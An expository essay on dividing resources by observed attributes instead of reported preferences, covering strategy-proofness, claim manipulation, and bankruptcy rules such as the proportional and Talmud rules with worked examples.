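# Dividing a resource without asking people what they value: what such rules can and cannot guarantee

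## Dividing by observed facts instead of reported values

Fair division is the part of economics and game theory that studies how to split something among several people with a claim to it, such as an estate among heirs, a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors, or places on a course among applicants. Much of the theory starts from what the recipients want, using a procedure that collects rankings, bids or choices and turns them into shares. Many systems in use rely on observed facts instead. A bankruptcy court looks at the size of each debt, a transplant service at test results, and a welfare office at earnings and the number of children in the household. A formula or ranking then determines who gets what.

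Attribute-based rules compute each share from observed facts about the recipients, called attributes, and don't use reports of the recipients' values. A recipient's value for a share is how much they want it, which only they know.

In serial dictatorship, a common way of handing out jobs and school places, the organiser puts people in order and each in turn takes their favourite remaining item. The order may come from an attribute such as an exam score, but the result also depends on what people pick. An auction collects more information, because a bid also shows how strongly someone wants an item. Other rules collect only part of each person's ranking. *Visibly Fair Mechanisms* (Bó, Caspari and Khanna, 2025) describes how India assigns its elite civil servants to states in order of exam rank. Since 2017, each officer has ranked the states within each of five zones and then ranked the zones,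 but cannot submit a single ranking of all the states.

### Choosing the facts

Most of the ethical judgment lies in choosing which attributes count. *Fair Distribution*, a 2002 textbook chapter by Moulin, retells an old story about four children and a flute, and matches each child to a principle. Compensation for a disadvantage favors the child who has far fewer toys than the others. Reward for effort favors the one who worked hard to clean and repair the flute. Rights that exist independently of any use favor the one whose father owns it. Fitness, meaning that the flute should go where it does the most good, favors the one who can play it. An adult could check all of these facts without asking any child how much he wants the flute, but who gets it depends on which fact the adult counts.

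Once someone has picked the attributes, the mildest fairness test is equal treatment of equals, which requires that two recipients with the same attributes get the same share. *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation* (Shende and Purohit, 2020) states the version for lotteries that ask for rankings, where two people who report the same preferences must face the same odds. Any formula that ignores names passes the attribute version, so passing it shows little. If a failed firm owes 1,000 to a bank and 1,000 to a pensioner, the two are equals under a formula that counts only debts, but not under one that also counts wealth. The test also doesn't limit how differently a formula can treat two people whose attributes differ only slightly.

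### Why misreporting cannot pay

A rule is strategy-proof if no recipient can ever gain by misreporting his or her values. For attribute-based rules the proof takes two lines:

Let *a* stand for everyone's attributes and *r* for anything people might say about their values. Recipient *i* receives *f*ᵢ(*a*).

Because the reports *r* do not appear in *f*ᵢ(*a*), changing them does not change anyone's share, so no person or group can make anyone better off by misreporting.

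Bhattacharya and Khare, in *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (2026), use the same argument for a rule that always returns one fixed division, which is strategy-proof "because it does not depend on the reported preferences". A group can collude to manipulate a rule that no individual can manipulate alone. *Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms with Best of Both Worlds Fairness and Efficiency* (2024) describes a stronger property, group strategy-proofness, under which no group can coordinate its misreports so that at least one member gains and no member loses. Attribute-based rules also have this property, because they do not depend on reported preferences.

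It is a cheap guarantee. A rule that gives everything to the tallest recipient also has it.

### What people can do instead

Strategy-proofness only ensures that recipients can't gain by misreporting their values. They can still get a larger share by falsifying, changing, splitting, merging or transferring whatever the rule counts, which is called attribute manipulation, and they can also leave.

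The crudest way to manipulate such a rule is to falsify the facts, for example by forging a payslip or inflating an invoice. How much someone gains by this depends on the formula as well as on the inspectors. Moulin gives the example of a computer server that processes one job at a time for several users, who all want their jobs done early. If the operator draws the order at random from an urn containing one labelled ball per job, two users with five jobs each have an even chance of the first slot. If one of them also files ten dummy jobs, her chance rises to three in four, and she can run her real jobs sooner. If the operator instead takes one job from each user per round, she gains nothing from the dummy jobs, because they sit at the end of her own list.

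People sometimes gain by hiding a fact about themselves. *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021) studies treatment that a health service rations through priority categories. Patients in its model do not care which category their dose comes from, so they have no values to misreport. "Strategy-proof" instead means that a patient who gets nothing would still get nothing after dropping in priority, so hiding one's eligibility for a category never helps. Some formulas provide this guarantee about attributes and others don't. According to *Strategyproof Maximum Matching under Dichotomous Agent Preferences* (2025), the healthcare model does not let patients falsely make themselves eligible, so a real clinic would still have to verify eligibility.

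Checking documents doesn't stop people from changing the facts being checked. Social programmes often give priority by earnings or family size, as Tokarski notes in *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026), and a parent who turns down extra shifts to stay under an earnings ceiling has not lied. Whether changing a fact in this way counts as abuse depends on the purpose of the rule. A firm that pays by output, for example, presumably wants its staff to change their output.

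Recipients can also gain under some rules by splitting or merging their claims. Moulin uses an example with five claims of 20, 16, 10, 8 and 6 on a pot of 20. A rule that gives everyone the same amount, up to the size of their claim, gives each claimant 4. If the largest claimant splits her claim between two companies with claims of 10 each, each of the six claims receives 3.33 and she collects 6.67. A rule that tries to equalise everyone's losses can instead reward merging. On the original numbers, it gives about 1.3 to the claim of 10 and nothing to the claim of 8, but if their holders merge them into a single claim of 18, they collect about 6.7 between them. Under the proportional rule, which gives everyone the same fraction of their claim, claimants cannot increase their combined share by splitting, merging or transferring claims, but a claimant can still gain by inflating a claim.

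A person can leave an arrangement without tampering with anything. Moulin gives the example of a pianist, Teresa, and a violinist, David, who earned $50,000 and $100,000 a year before they formed a duo. If the duo brings in $190,000 and they split it equally, each gets $95,000, and David would earn more by going back to his orchestra. One of the solutions Moulin discusses gives each of them at least their old salary and otherwise keeps the shares as equal as possible, so David gets $100,000 and Teresa $90,000.

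### When ignoring values wastes nothing

A division is Pareto-efficient if no other division would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Suppose the organiser can divide a single good, such as money or flour, as finely as necessary, and everyone always wants more of it. Then every division that hands out the whole amount is Pareto-efficient, because giving one person more means giving someone else less, which makes them worse off. This holds whatever facts the formula uses to set the shares, relevant or not. Moulin therefore treats efficiency as automatic in his basic model of claims.

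Equal division can fail when some people don't want more. If ten hours of overtime are split equally between a worker who wants two hours and a worker who wants eight, moving three hours from the first to the second would please both. The uniform rule instead asks each person for their best amount and then applies a common limit. When each person has a single best amount and likes a share less the further it lies from that amount on either side, this is the only efficient and strategy-proof rule that treats equals equally, according to *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025). According to a theorem in the same paper, no rule for preferences without that shape is efficient, strategy-proof and at least as good for everyone as an equal share.

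The assumption of a single good matters more in practice. Suppose an organiser has ten apples and ten pears to divide between Ann, who eats only apples, and Ben, who eats only pears. Their attributes are identical, so an attribute-based rule that treats equals equally and hands out all the fruit gives each of them five apples and five pears. The equal split is strategy-proof. It is also envy-free, meaning that no recipient prefers another's share to their own, because the two baskets are the same. But half the fruit goes to waste, and both would be better off if Ann had all the apples and Ben had all the pears.

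A better formula wouldn't help unless people's tastes happen to show up in some observed attribute. If Ann and Ben swapped tastes, the formula would have the same inputs and return the same baskets. Bó and colleagues make the general point that a mechanism with no preference reports can still use priorities, capacities, types and administrative aims, but cannot distinguish two situations that differ only in what people want. In their example, there are two officers and two states, and a cap lets only one of the officers serve in the first state. The mechanism sends each officer to the state that the other would prefer. Swapping posts would suit both officers and still respect the cap, but the organiser never asked for the preferences that would reveal this. Ann and Ben could trade afterwards, if the rule lets them and they can find each other. How much a real system loses by not asking is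 an empirical question, and American food banks provide one measurement.

### What asking could recover, and what it costs

A Pareto-efficient division can still produce far less total benefit than another division of the same good. Moulin gives an example with two recipients. The first gets 2 units of benefit from every unit of the good. The second gets 1 per unit up to ten units and 4 per unit after that. If twenty units are split equally, the benefits are 20 and 10, a total of 30. If the second recipient gets everything, the total is 50. Both divisions are Pareto-efficient, so the equal split wastes 20 units of benefit only if waste is measured by the total. Maximising the total also has the odd result that the first recipient gets everything when there are ten units to share, but loses it all if the supply doubles.

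Asking people how much they would benefit cannot work when there is one good and no payments. Everyone prefers a larger share, so everyone would give whichever answer earns it, and a strategy-proof rule must therefore give a person the same amount whatever he or she answers. Tokarski makes the same point for any number of goods. If one person wants every good ten times as much as another does, the two still rank every package in the same order, and no rule without money can get them to reveal the difference. Such a rule can elicit only relative preferences, meaning how much someone likes one good compared with another. So for a single good, using an attribute-based rule loses no information that a plain question could have recovered. Learning more requires making people give up money or time, which has its own drawbacks.

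When there are several goods, people's answers do carry information, and some of it may concern need. Tokarski cites a 2023 study by Cook and colleagues, which found that poorer households are less selective when they apply for affordable housing. He suggests a faster waiting list for applicants who agree to take any suitable unit, alongside slower lists for particular developments. People in precarious informal living arrangements often cannot document their situation, so a formula based on documents will miss them. Their willingness to give up choice could partly substitute for the missing paperwork. This works only where needier people are less picky. Tokarski's counterexample is specialised schooling, where a strong preference for one programme may indicate a special need.

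Asking people what they value can also give them a reason to misreport, a problem that attribute-based rules avoid. Shende and Purohit study lotteries for indivisible objects. The only strategy-proof and envy-free rule they had known of was equal division, which gives everyone the same chance of every object. They call it "almost always inefficient" because it ignores what people want. They construct a new family of rules that respond to rankings and keep both properties, but they also prove that with three or more people, any strategy-proof and envy-free rule must sometimes fail to give everyone their favourite object, even when no two people have the same favourite.

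Bhattacharya and Khare identify exactly when a rule for dividing something like land or broadcasting time between two people can be strategy-proof, envy-free and Pareto-efficient. Each person receives one unbroken stretch and always prefers a stretch to any smaller part of it. Each person's balanced cut is the one point at which they find the left and right pieces equally attractive. A rule can meet all three conditions only if the preferences it must allow for have at most two different balanced cuts among them. If only length matters, every balanced cut is at the midpoint, so a rule can meet all three conditions by giving each person half, without asking them anything.

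Some people can lose when the organiser asks for more comparisons. Bó and colleagues construct a case in which a rule that doesn't collect every comparison gives every officer except the top-ranked one their first choice. When the organiser collects full rankings and lets officers choose in order of merit, the top-ranked officer gets her favourite post and every other officer drops to a second choice. Someone may therefore have good reason to prefer the rule that collects less information. Bó and colleagues warn against treating the example as an argument against asking, and in their simulations of markets with 50 officers and 50 posts, average welfare rose as the mechanism collected more comparisons.

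### Envy that a rule has to defend

With one good that everyone wants, only equal division is envy-free. If one person gets 4 and another gets 6, the first would rather have the 6. Any rule that gives more to people who are owed more, work more or need more therefore creates envy, and whoever runs it should explain to those who get less why debt, work or need justifies a larger share.

Systems that rank people by merit have a worked-out version of this argument. Their standard is that no one should have *justified* envy. An applicant's envy is justified, and she has a legitimate grievance, if someone ranked below her holds a place that she would prefer to her own. The lower-ranked person may also envy her, but has no such grievance. Courts have enforced something close to this standard. Bó and colleagues cite a 2025 case in Brazil in which a federal judge blocked the Federal University of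 Bahia from hiring a lower-scoring quota applicant and awarded the only vacancy to the top scorer in the exam. They also cite testimony to the Italian parliament that the national scheme for transferring teachers attracts more than 1,000 lawsuits a year over breaches of priority. These disputes took the ranking for granted. The test for justified envy does not address the objection that exam marks are the wrong thing to count.

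### Four kinds of dissatisfaction

People can have no reason to envy anyone else's share and still receive less than they are due. For example, two diabetics with identical prescriptions who each receive half the insulin they need have no reason to envy each other, but both are short. In a bankruptcy, nearly every creditor is in this position. No formula can prevent this, because the claims add up to more than the money, so a formula can only determine how the shortfall is spread.

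A person or group that could do better alone has a different kind of complaint, because they are comparing their share with what they could get by leaving. David gets $95,000 from the duo and could get $100,000 elsewhere, so he has this complaint even though he envies nobody. Game theorists measure it as the difference, $5,000, and they do the same for any group that might leave together. Of the four complaints, only this one comes with a credible threat. Meeting it can create another complaint. If David gets $100,000, Teresa is left with $90,000 and has a reason to envy him.

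People may object to the procedure because nobody asked them what they wanted. Ann might resent this even if the formula had given her all ten apples, and experiments have tested how far being heard changes what people accept. Any attribute-based rule is open to this complaint because it does not ask people what they value. But not asking also hides some of the other grievances. In 2006 the US Military Academy asked each cadet to rank the branches of the Army and to state, for each branch, whether he would serve longer in exchange for higher priority there. He could not indicate on the form that he preferred his second-choice branch on normal terms to his first choice with the longer service. When the Academy gave him the first choice with the longer service, and a lower-ranked cadet got the place he preferred, its files showed no breach of the merit order. Bó and colleagues treat this as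 a tool that an organiser can use deliberately to pursue other goals without visible unfairness. A low number of recorded grievances is therefore poor evidence that people are content with a rule that never asked them.

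## Creditors of a bankrupt estate

When a bankrupt firm or a dead debtor leaves too little money to pay every debt, someone has to decide how much each creditor gets. Economists call this a claims problem. The creditors have claims *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, whose total *C* is larger than the estate *E*. A division rule gives them awards *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, which must add up to *E*. No award can be negative or exceed the creditor's claim.

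Dividing a bankrupt estate is among the simplest uses of attribute-based rules because each creditor has only one attribute, the size of their claim. The difficulties are choosing a rule and accounting for how creditors may change their claims.

### Four rules

In the formulas below, *a* or *b* is whatever number makes the awards add up to the estate.

- Proportional rule: *x*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ × *E*/*C*. Everyone gets the same fraction of her claim.
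- Constrained equal awards: *x*ᵢ = min(*c*ᵢ, *a*). Everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than her claim.
- Constrained equal losses: *x*ᵢ = max(0, *c*ᵢ − *b*). Everyone loses the same amount, except that nobody loses more than her claim.
- Talmud rule: *x*ᵢ = min(*c*ᵢ/2, *a*) if the estate is at most half of the total claims, and *x*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ − min(*c*ᵢ/2, *b*) if it is larger. Small estates follow equal awards, but nobody gets more than half her claim. Large estates follow equal losses, but nobody loses more than half.

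Modern law often uses the proportional rule. Aumann (2002), in *Game Theory in the Talmud*, gives the usual rationale that every dollar of debt deserves the same treatment, whoever holds it. He doesn't think this is the only reasonable system. If the estate is smaller than every debt, for example, one could argue that the part of each claim that exceeds the estate is irrelevant, because "you cannot get more than there is", so an equal split makes sense. The equal-awards rule protects small creditors, while the equal-losses rule favors large ones.

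### The Mishnah's three estates

The Mishnah, a compendium of Jewish law from around 200 CE and the older layer of the Talmud, contains a worked example. A man dies leaving three widows, whom Aumann calls Ketura, Hagar and Sara, with marriage contracts worth 100, 200 and 300 respectively. The Mishnah gives each widow's share of an estate of 100, 200 or 300, but no formula. The table compares these shares with those under the four rules, in the order Ketura, Hagar, Sara.

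| Estate | Mishnah | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | 16⅔, 33⅓, 50 | 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | 0, 0, 100 | 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50, 75, 75 | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 | 66⅔, 66⅔, 66⅔ | 0, 50, 150 | 50, 75, 75 |
| 300 | 50, 100, 150 | 50, 100, 150 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 200 | 50, 100, 150 |

Under equal losses, when the estate is 200, the creditors must lose 400 in total. An equal three-way split would take 133⅓ from each, which is more than Ketura's claim of 100. She therefore loses her whole claim, and Hagar and Sara lose 150 each.

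The Mishnah's figures match equal awards when the estate is 100 and the proportional rule when it is 300. The middle row matches neither, and it baffled commentators for centuries. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* (Schecter, 2012) quotes the eleventh-century rabbi Alfasi, who wrote that his predecessors had discussed the passage at length and "were unable to make sense of it". One modern scholar suspected copying errors. Many authorities rejected the passage. Maimonides, whose twelfth-century code is still canonical, adopted equal awards instead.

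The Talmud rule matches all nine numbers, but it would be easy to invent a formula that does. Zvi Menahem Piniles proposed another in the nineteenth century. His rule agrees with the Talmud rule when the estate is at most half the total claims, as it is in all three of the Mishnah's cases. Above that point, it gives each widow half her claim and divides the rest by equal awards. With an estate of 400, Piniles's rule gives the widows 83⅓, 133⅓ and 183⅓, and the Talmud rule gives them 50, 125 and 225. Since both rules fit the Mishnah's figures, the case for the Talmud rule has to rest on other evidence or arguments.

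### The contested garment

The contested garment rule comes from a passage elsewhere in the Mishnah about two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half, and the Mishnah awards them three quarters and one quarter. The medieval commentator Rashi explained that the person who claims half concedes the other half, so only half is in dispute, and the two claimants split that half equally.

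For two claims on an estate, the contested-garment rule is

*x*₁ = (*E* + min(*c*₁, *E*) − min(*c*₂, *E*)) / 2,

and the other claimant gets the rest. Each side first receives whatever the other concedes, and they share the remainder equally. Piniles's rule fails this test, since it would divide the garment 62.5 to 37.5.

The same reasoning appears in an inheritance case. A man's widow marries his brother, as Biblical law required when a man died childless, and soon gives birth to a boy who could be the son of either man. The brother, who already has two sons, dies, and then the grandfather dies. The boy says he is the first man's only son and claims half of the grandfather's estate. The two sons say he is their brother and claim two thirds between them. He concedes half to them, they concede a third to him, and the two sides split the remaining sixth equally. The boy gets 5/12 and the two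 sons get 7/12.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler connected this principle to the three widows in a 1985 paper. In the Mishnah's division of 200, Ketura and Hagar receive 125 between them. If they divided that 125 by the contested-garment rule, Ketura would concede 25 to Hagar, because she claims only 100, and they would split the remaining 100. Ketura would get 50 and Hagar 75, which is what the Mishnah gives them. Ketura and Sara also receive 125 between them, and the rule again gives 50 to Ketura and 75 to the other widow. Hagar and Sara receive 150 between them, and since each claims all of it, they get 75 each.

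The other rules fail this check. Under equal awards, Ketura and Hagar would have 133⅓ between them, which the contested-garment rule would divide into 50 and 83⅓ instead of equally. Under the proportional rule they would have 100, which the contested-garment rule would divide equally, but Ketura gets only a third of it. Aumann and Maschler proved that for any number of creditors, any claims and any estate, exactly one division passes the check for every pair, and that the Talmud rule gives this division.

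Their proof was algebraic, but the political scientist Marek Kaminski later found one that uses connected glass vessels. Each claim is represented by an hourglass whose lower bulb holds half the claim and whose upper bulb holds the other half. All the hourglasses have the same height and width, so a smaller claim has a longer neck, and the necks hold almost nothing. A thin tube connects the hourglasses at the bottom, and the estate is poured in as liquid. With two hourglasses, the liquid first rises equally in both. When the smaller lower bulb is full, all further liquid goes to the larger claim until its owner's loss falls to half the smaller claim. After that, both upper bulbs fill equally. These are the three stages of the contested-garment rule, for an estate below both claims, between them, and above both.

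With many hourglasses, the liquid still settles at one level, so the division between every pair of creditors agrees with the contested-garment rule. Any other division that agreed with the rule for every pair would also have to fill all the hourglasses to a common level. Because a higher level always takes more liquid, only one level uses exactly the amount in the estate, so no other division can satisfy the rule for every pair.

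How well this explains the Mishnah depends on whether its author would have applied a rule about garments to debts. Schecter points out that two people's claims to the same part of a garment can't both be valid, whereas all three widows really are creditors. Aumann and Maschler also offered a possible reason for switching rules at one half. In some cases, Talmudic law gives a lender no right to seize the borrower's property if it is worth less than half of the loan. According to Rashi, such a lender must have been relying on the borrower's character instead. A creditor who never expected the property to cover the loan may see any payment as a gain, while one who did may see any shortfall as a loss.

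### The smallest possible complaint

Aumann and Maschler found the link to game theory before the link to the garment. They first tried a solution concept from cooperative game theory that didn't fit. Then they tried another, the nucleolus, which reproduced all nine numbers after what Aumann remembered as fifteen minutes of work. They didn't believe the rabbis could have known the concept, so they looked for a simpler principle that would give the same answer.

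The nucleolus is built from complaints like the violinist David's. A group's complaint, which game theorists also call its excess, is what the group could secure alone minus what the rule gives it. For an estate, the usual assumption is that a group can secure whatever is left after every creditor outside the group has been paid in full, or nothing if nothing is left. With an estate of 200, Hagar and Sara can secure 100, because Ketura can take at most 100. Apart from all three creditors together, no other group can secure anything.

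| Group | Could secure | Complaint, Talmud rule | Complaint, proportional | Complaint, equal awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketura | 0 | −50 | −33⅓ | −66⅔ |
| Hagar | 0 | −75 | −66⅔ | −66⅔ |
| Sara | 0 | −75 | −100 | −66⅔ |
| Ketura and Hagar | 0 | −125 | −100 | −133⅓ |
| Ketura and Sara | 0 | −125 | −133⅓ | −133⅓ |
| Hagar and Sara | 100 | −50 | −66⅔ | −33⅓ |

A negative complaint means that a group gets more than it could secure on its own. All the complaints here are negative, and none can be positive under any of the four rules. Creditors outside the group never get more than their claims, so the group always gets at least what would be left after paying them in full. Therefore, no group of creditors can do better by leaving.

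The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. The largest complaint is −50 under the Talmud rule and −33⅓ under the other two rules in the table. No division can bring it below −50, because giving Ketura less than 50 would raise her own complaint, and giving her more would raise the joint complaint of Hagar and Sara. So Ketura must get 50. Hagar and Sara split the remaining 150 equally, because any other split would raise the complaint of whichever one got less. Aumann and Maschler proved that the nucleolus and the Talmud rule agree in every claims problem.

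This is a strong result about the rule, but how well it supports the rule's fairness depends on the assumption about what groups of creditors can secure. With an estate of 100, no group smaller than all three creditors can secure anything, so the sizes of their claims don't affect the calculation and each gets the same amount. Someone who thinks a creditor owed 300 should still get more than one owed 100 will not find the argument convincing.

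### Merging, splitting and transferring

So far the creditors' claims have been fixed. In practice, creditors can sell their claims, pool them or assign part of them to a relative or a subsidiary, all without lying about the total debt. The previous section gave examples of profitable splitting and merging. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) add an example of a profitable transfer in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*.

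Suppose a firm with 6 to distribute owes 1 to Ida, 3 to Jonas and 3 to Karl. The equal awards rule gives them 1, 2.5 and 2.5, so Ida and Jonas get 3.5 between them. If Jonas first transfers one unit of his claim to Ida, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone gets 2. Ida and Jonas now have 4 between them. Jonas gets half a unit less than before, but if Ida pays him 0.75 afterwards, both end up 0.25 ahead. Karl loses half a unit even though his claim hasn't changed.

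The table shows what Ida and Jonas get jointly from this and two other rearrangements.

| What they do | New claims | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 3, 3 | 3.43 | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| Jonas transfers 1 to Ida | 2, 2, 3 | 3.43 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Jonas splits his claim in two | 1, 1.5, 1.5, 3 | 3.43 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Ida and Jonas merge | 4, 3 | 3.43 | 3 | 3.5 |

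The Talmud rule gives the same results as equal losses here, because the estate covers most of the claims and no creditor loses close to half of their claim.

Under equal awards, creditors can gain by splitting claims but not by merging them. The rule puts the same cap on every claim, so any part of Jonas's claim above the cap earns him nothing. He gains by moving that part to where it falls below the cap, either to Ida's claim or to a new claim of his own. If two claims *p* and *q* merge while the cap stays at *a*, the merged claim gets min(*p* + *q*, *a*), which is never more than the min(*p*, *a*) + min(*q*, *a*) that the two claims got separately. If this leaves money over, the cap rises until the money runs out. The other creditors get at least as much under the higher cap, so the merged pair gets no more than before.

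Equal losses instead discourages splitting and encourages merging, because every claim that gets anything bears the same loss *b*, and two claims that merge bear it once instead of twice. Two creditors can also gain from a transfer. If Ida gives Jonas her whole claim, the pair gets 3.5, the same as if they had merged.

The Talmud rule deters creditors from merging claims when the estate is below half of the total claims, from splitting them when it is above half, and from doing either when it is exactly half. This follows from a 2007 result by Moreno-Ternero, cited in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026). The widows' estate of 200 is below half, and Sara could gain by splitting her claim into two of 150. Each of the four claims would then get 50, so she would collect 100 instead of 75.

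### Why only the proportional rule deters both

Under the proportional rule, a group's joint award is *E*/*C* times the sum of its claims. Merging, splitting or transferring claims within the group doesn't change that sum, so it can't change the joint award.

No other rule has this property. Merging and splitting reverse each other, so if one lowered a group's total, the other would raise it. A rule that deters both must therefore leave the total unchanged. Suppose Hagar splits her claim of 200 on the estate of 200 into 200 claims of 1. Her total stays the same. Ketura and Sara then merge their claims into a single claim of 400 and split that into 400 claims of 1. Their joint total stays the same, so what is left for Hagar does too. There are now 600 identical claims on an estate of 200. If the rule treats equals equally, each claim gets ⅓, and Hagar gets 66⅔, which is her proportional share.

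The argument works for any claims that are whole numbers or fractions, and it extends to all other numbers if awards must change smoothly with the claims. O'Neill proved a version of the theorem in 1982. *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (2022) shows that a weaker condition is enough when all claims are positive whole numbers or fractions, namely that identical claimants cannot gain by merging or splitting.

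Dividing the estate equally among the creditors, whatever their claims, would also make transfers pointless, as Ju and colleagues note, so ruling out transfers does not by itself single out the proportional rule. With three or more creditors, adding the condition that a claim of zero gets nothing leaves only the proportional rule. Ju and colleagues also show that it is enough to rule out transfers between two people, which are the easiest to arrange, and they extend the theorem to people with several attributes.

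Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, places the proportional rule in the middle of a continuous family. He starts from three conditions besides equal treatment. Any pair's awards must be what the rule would give them if they divided their joint award alone. If the estate turns out smaller than announced, dividing it among the awards already promised must give the same result as starting again from the original claims. If it turns out larger, dividing the extra among the unpaid parts of the claims must also give the same result as starting again. The rules that meet all the conditions are equal awards, equal losses and a family between them with one parameter *θ*, which runs from minus infinity at equal awards to plus infinity at equal losses. For *θ* other than zero, each award solves

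(*e*^(*θx*ᵢ) − 1) = *λ* (*e*^(*θc*ᵢ) − 1),

with the same *λ* for everyone. At *θ* = 0 the awards are proportional.

Creditors can gain by merging or splitting claims under other rules, but not under the proportional rule. Suppose there are claims of 1, 1 and 2 on an estate of 2. If the two small claims merge, there are two equal claims of 2, and each gets 1. The proportional rule also gives the small claims 1 in total before the merger, so merging changes nothing. Rules that lean toward equal losses give them less than 1 in total, so their holders gain by merging. Rules that lean toward equal awards give them more than 1 in total, so a creditor with a claim of 2 gains by splitting it into two claims of 1.

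The Talmud rule is not in this family, because its result can depend on when the estate's true size becomes known. Suppose the executor announces an estate of 300 and promises the widows 50, 100 and 150, but then finds only 200. Applying the rule to the original claims gives 50, 75 and 75. Applying it to the promises instead gives 25, 62.5 and 112.5. Sara would want the executor to use the promises, and Ketura would want him to use the original claims.

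An organiser who expects only one kind of manipulation has more rules to choose from. If creditors can easily merge but can't easily create new claimants, equal awards is safe. *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules* (Yin, Calleja and Izquierdo Aznar, 2025) characterizes equal awards by its resistance to merging, together with consistency and a technical independence condition, and equal losses by the mirror image of these conditions.

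### When creditors choose what to claim

Merging and splitting claims leave their total unchanged. A creditor who can inflate her claim has a much easier way to gain, and no sensible rule prevents this, because under all four rules raising a claim never reduces the award and often increases it.

Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus studied the extreme case in 2012, where creditors may claim anything up to a common ceiling and the court applies its rule to whatever they claim. The rule must hand out the whole estate, give equal claims equal awards and never give a smaller claim a larger award. A set of claims is an equilibrium if no creditor could gain by changing only her own. As Zumer and colleagues summarize the result, in every equilibrium without randomization each creditor gets an equal share of the estate, or the ceiling if that is smaller.

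If the three widows can each claim up to the whole estate of 300, all of them can claim 300, and each then gets 100 under all four rules. Ketura recovers her entire true claim. If everyone had been honest, she would have got 50 under the proportional and Talmud rules and nothing under equal losses, while Sara would have got 150 or 200 under those rules instead of 100. If a court can't check claims, its choice of rule makes no difference to what creditors get in equilibrium.

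### When proof costs money

Real courts demand evidence and punish fraud, which makes lying expensive. But honest creditors also have to collect documents and pay lawyers, and if proof costs too much, they may claim less than they are due. Zumer and colleagues ask which rules and costs lead creditors to claim exactly what they are due.

In one model of bankruptcy, each creditor has a true entitlement and may claim any amount up to the whole estate. Supporting a claim costs *p*ᵀ per dollar of the true part and *p*ꟳ per dollar of any false part, where *p*ꟳ is at least *p*ᵀ. A creditor's payoff is her award minus these costs. The true entitlements add up to more than the estate, and each creditor assumes the others are honest.

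What matters about a rule is its marginal gain, meaning how much a creditor's award rises when she claims one more dollar. If supporting an honest dollar costs more than it adds to the award, she leaves it out. If a false dollar adds more than it costs, she puts it in. A rule is truthful in every possible case if and only if

*p*ᵀ ≤ the smallest marginal gain anywhere, and *p*ꟳ ≥ the largest marginal gain anywhere.

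The proportional rule guarantees truthful claims only if honest proof is free and each false dollar costs at least a dollar. When total claims *C* exceed the estate *E*, a creditor claiming *c*ᵢ gains *E* × (*C* − *c*ᵢ)/*C*² per additional dollar claimed, which can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Suppose an estate of 100 faces true claims of 100 and 5, and proof costs 10 cents per dollar. If the larger creditor claims the full 100, she gets 95.24. If she claims only 95, the claims add up to exactly the estate, so she gets all 95. She gives up 0.24 and saves 0.50 in proof. However cheap proof is, underclaiming is still profitable if the rival claim is small enough. Overclaiming can also be profitable. With the same estate, a creditor with a true claim of 5 against someone else's 99 initially gains about 92 cents per false dollar.

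Equal awards has a more severe form of the same problem. With the widows' estate of 300, Sara gets 100 whether she proves 300 or only 100, so she won't pay to prove the rest. Under equal losses, Ketura gets nothing even if she proves her whole claim, so she won't file one. The Talmud rule gives Sara 150 whether she proves 250 or 300.

No rule can avoid the problem completely. With *N* creditors, if a rule's awards vary smoothly apart from occasional kinks, the smallest marginal gain from claiming another dollar is at most 1/*N* and the largest is at least 1 − 1/*N*. Suppose everyone claims the whole estate, *E*. Someone gets at most *E*/*N*, an average of 1/*N* per dollar claimed, so she must have gained 1/*N* or less on some dollar. If everyone instead claims *E*/(*N* − 1), someone gets at least *E*/*N*, an average of 1 − 1/*N* per dollar, so she must have gained at least 1 − 1/*N* on some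 dollar. A rule can therefore be truthful only if proving a true claim costs at most 1/*N* per dollar and producing false proof costs at least 1 − 1/*N* per dollar.

One rule, which Zumer and colleagues call TAL-1/*N*, is truthful throughout that range. It guarantees each creditor 1/*N* of her claim and otherwise equalizes losses, so that *x*ᵢ = max(*c*ᵢ/*N*, *c*ᵢ − *b*). With two creditors it is the contested-garment rule, under which each extra dollar claimed always earns 50 cents, and no other rule matches it. With three or more creditors it differs from the Talmud rule, and it is not known whether another rule can match it.

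With three creditors, the limits are one third and two thirds. For the widows' estate of 300, TAL-1/3 gives Ketura 33⅓, Hagar 83⅓ and Sara 183⅓. Suppose proving a true claim costs 10 cents per dollar and proving a false one costs 70 cents. By leaving out 10 of her claim, Ketura would lose 3.33 and save 1, while Sara would lose 5 and save 1. By adding a false 10, Hagar would gain 5 and pay 7. None of the three has a reason to misstate her claim.

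Even though nobody lies, the widows still spend 60, a fifth of the estate, on proving claims of 600. A court can't always reduce that cost, because stricter checks on fraud often make honest proof more expensive too. TAL-1/*N* requires the lowest penalty on false claims, so it adds the least cost for honest creditors, but this advantage shrinks as the number of creditors grows. With 100 creditors, honest proof can cost at most 1 cent per dollar, and false proof must cost at least 99 cents.

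The criterion covers every possible set of claims, so a rule can fail it and still work well in a particular bankruptcy. In the widows' estate of 300, the proportional rule would also keep everyone honest as long as true proof costs at most 25 cents per dollar and false proof at least 42 cents. The model applies only when no claim exceeds the estate, which excludes many ordinary bankruptcies. That limit is natural in a dispute over a single object, but a bank may have lent a firm far more than the firm's remaining assets are worth. Even the Mishnah's estates of 100 and 200 are excluded. Fixed filing fees, and penalties that rise faster than the size of the lie, would also change the results.

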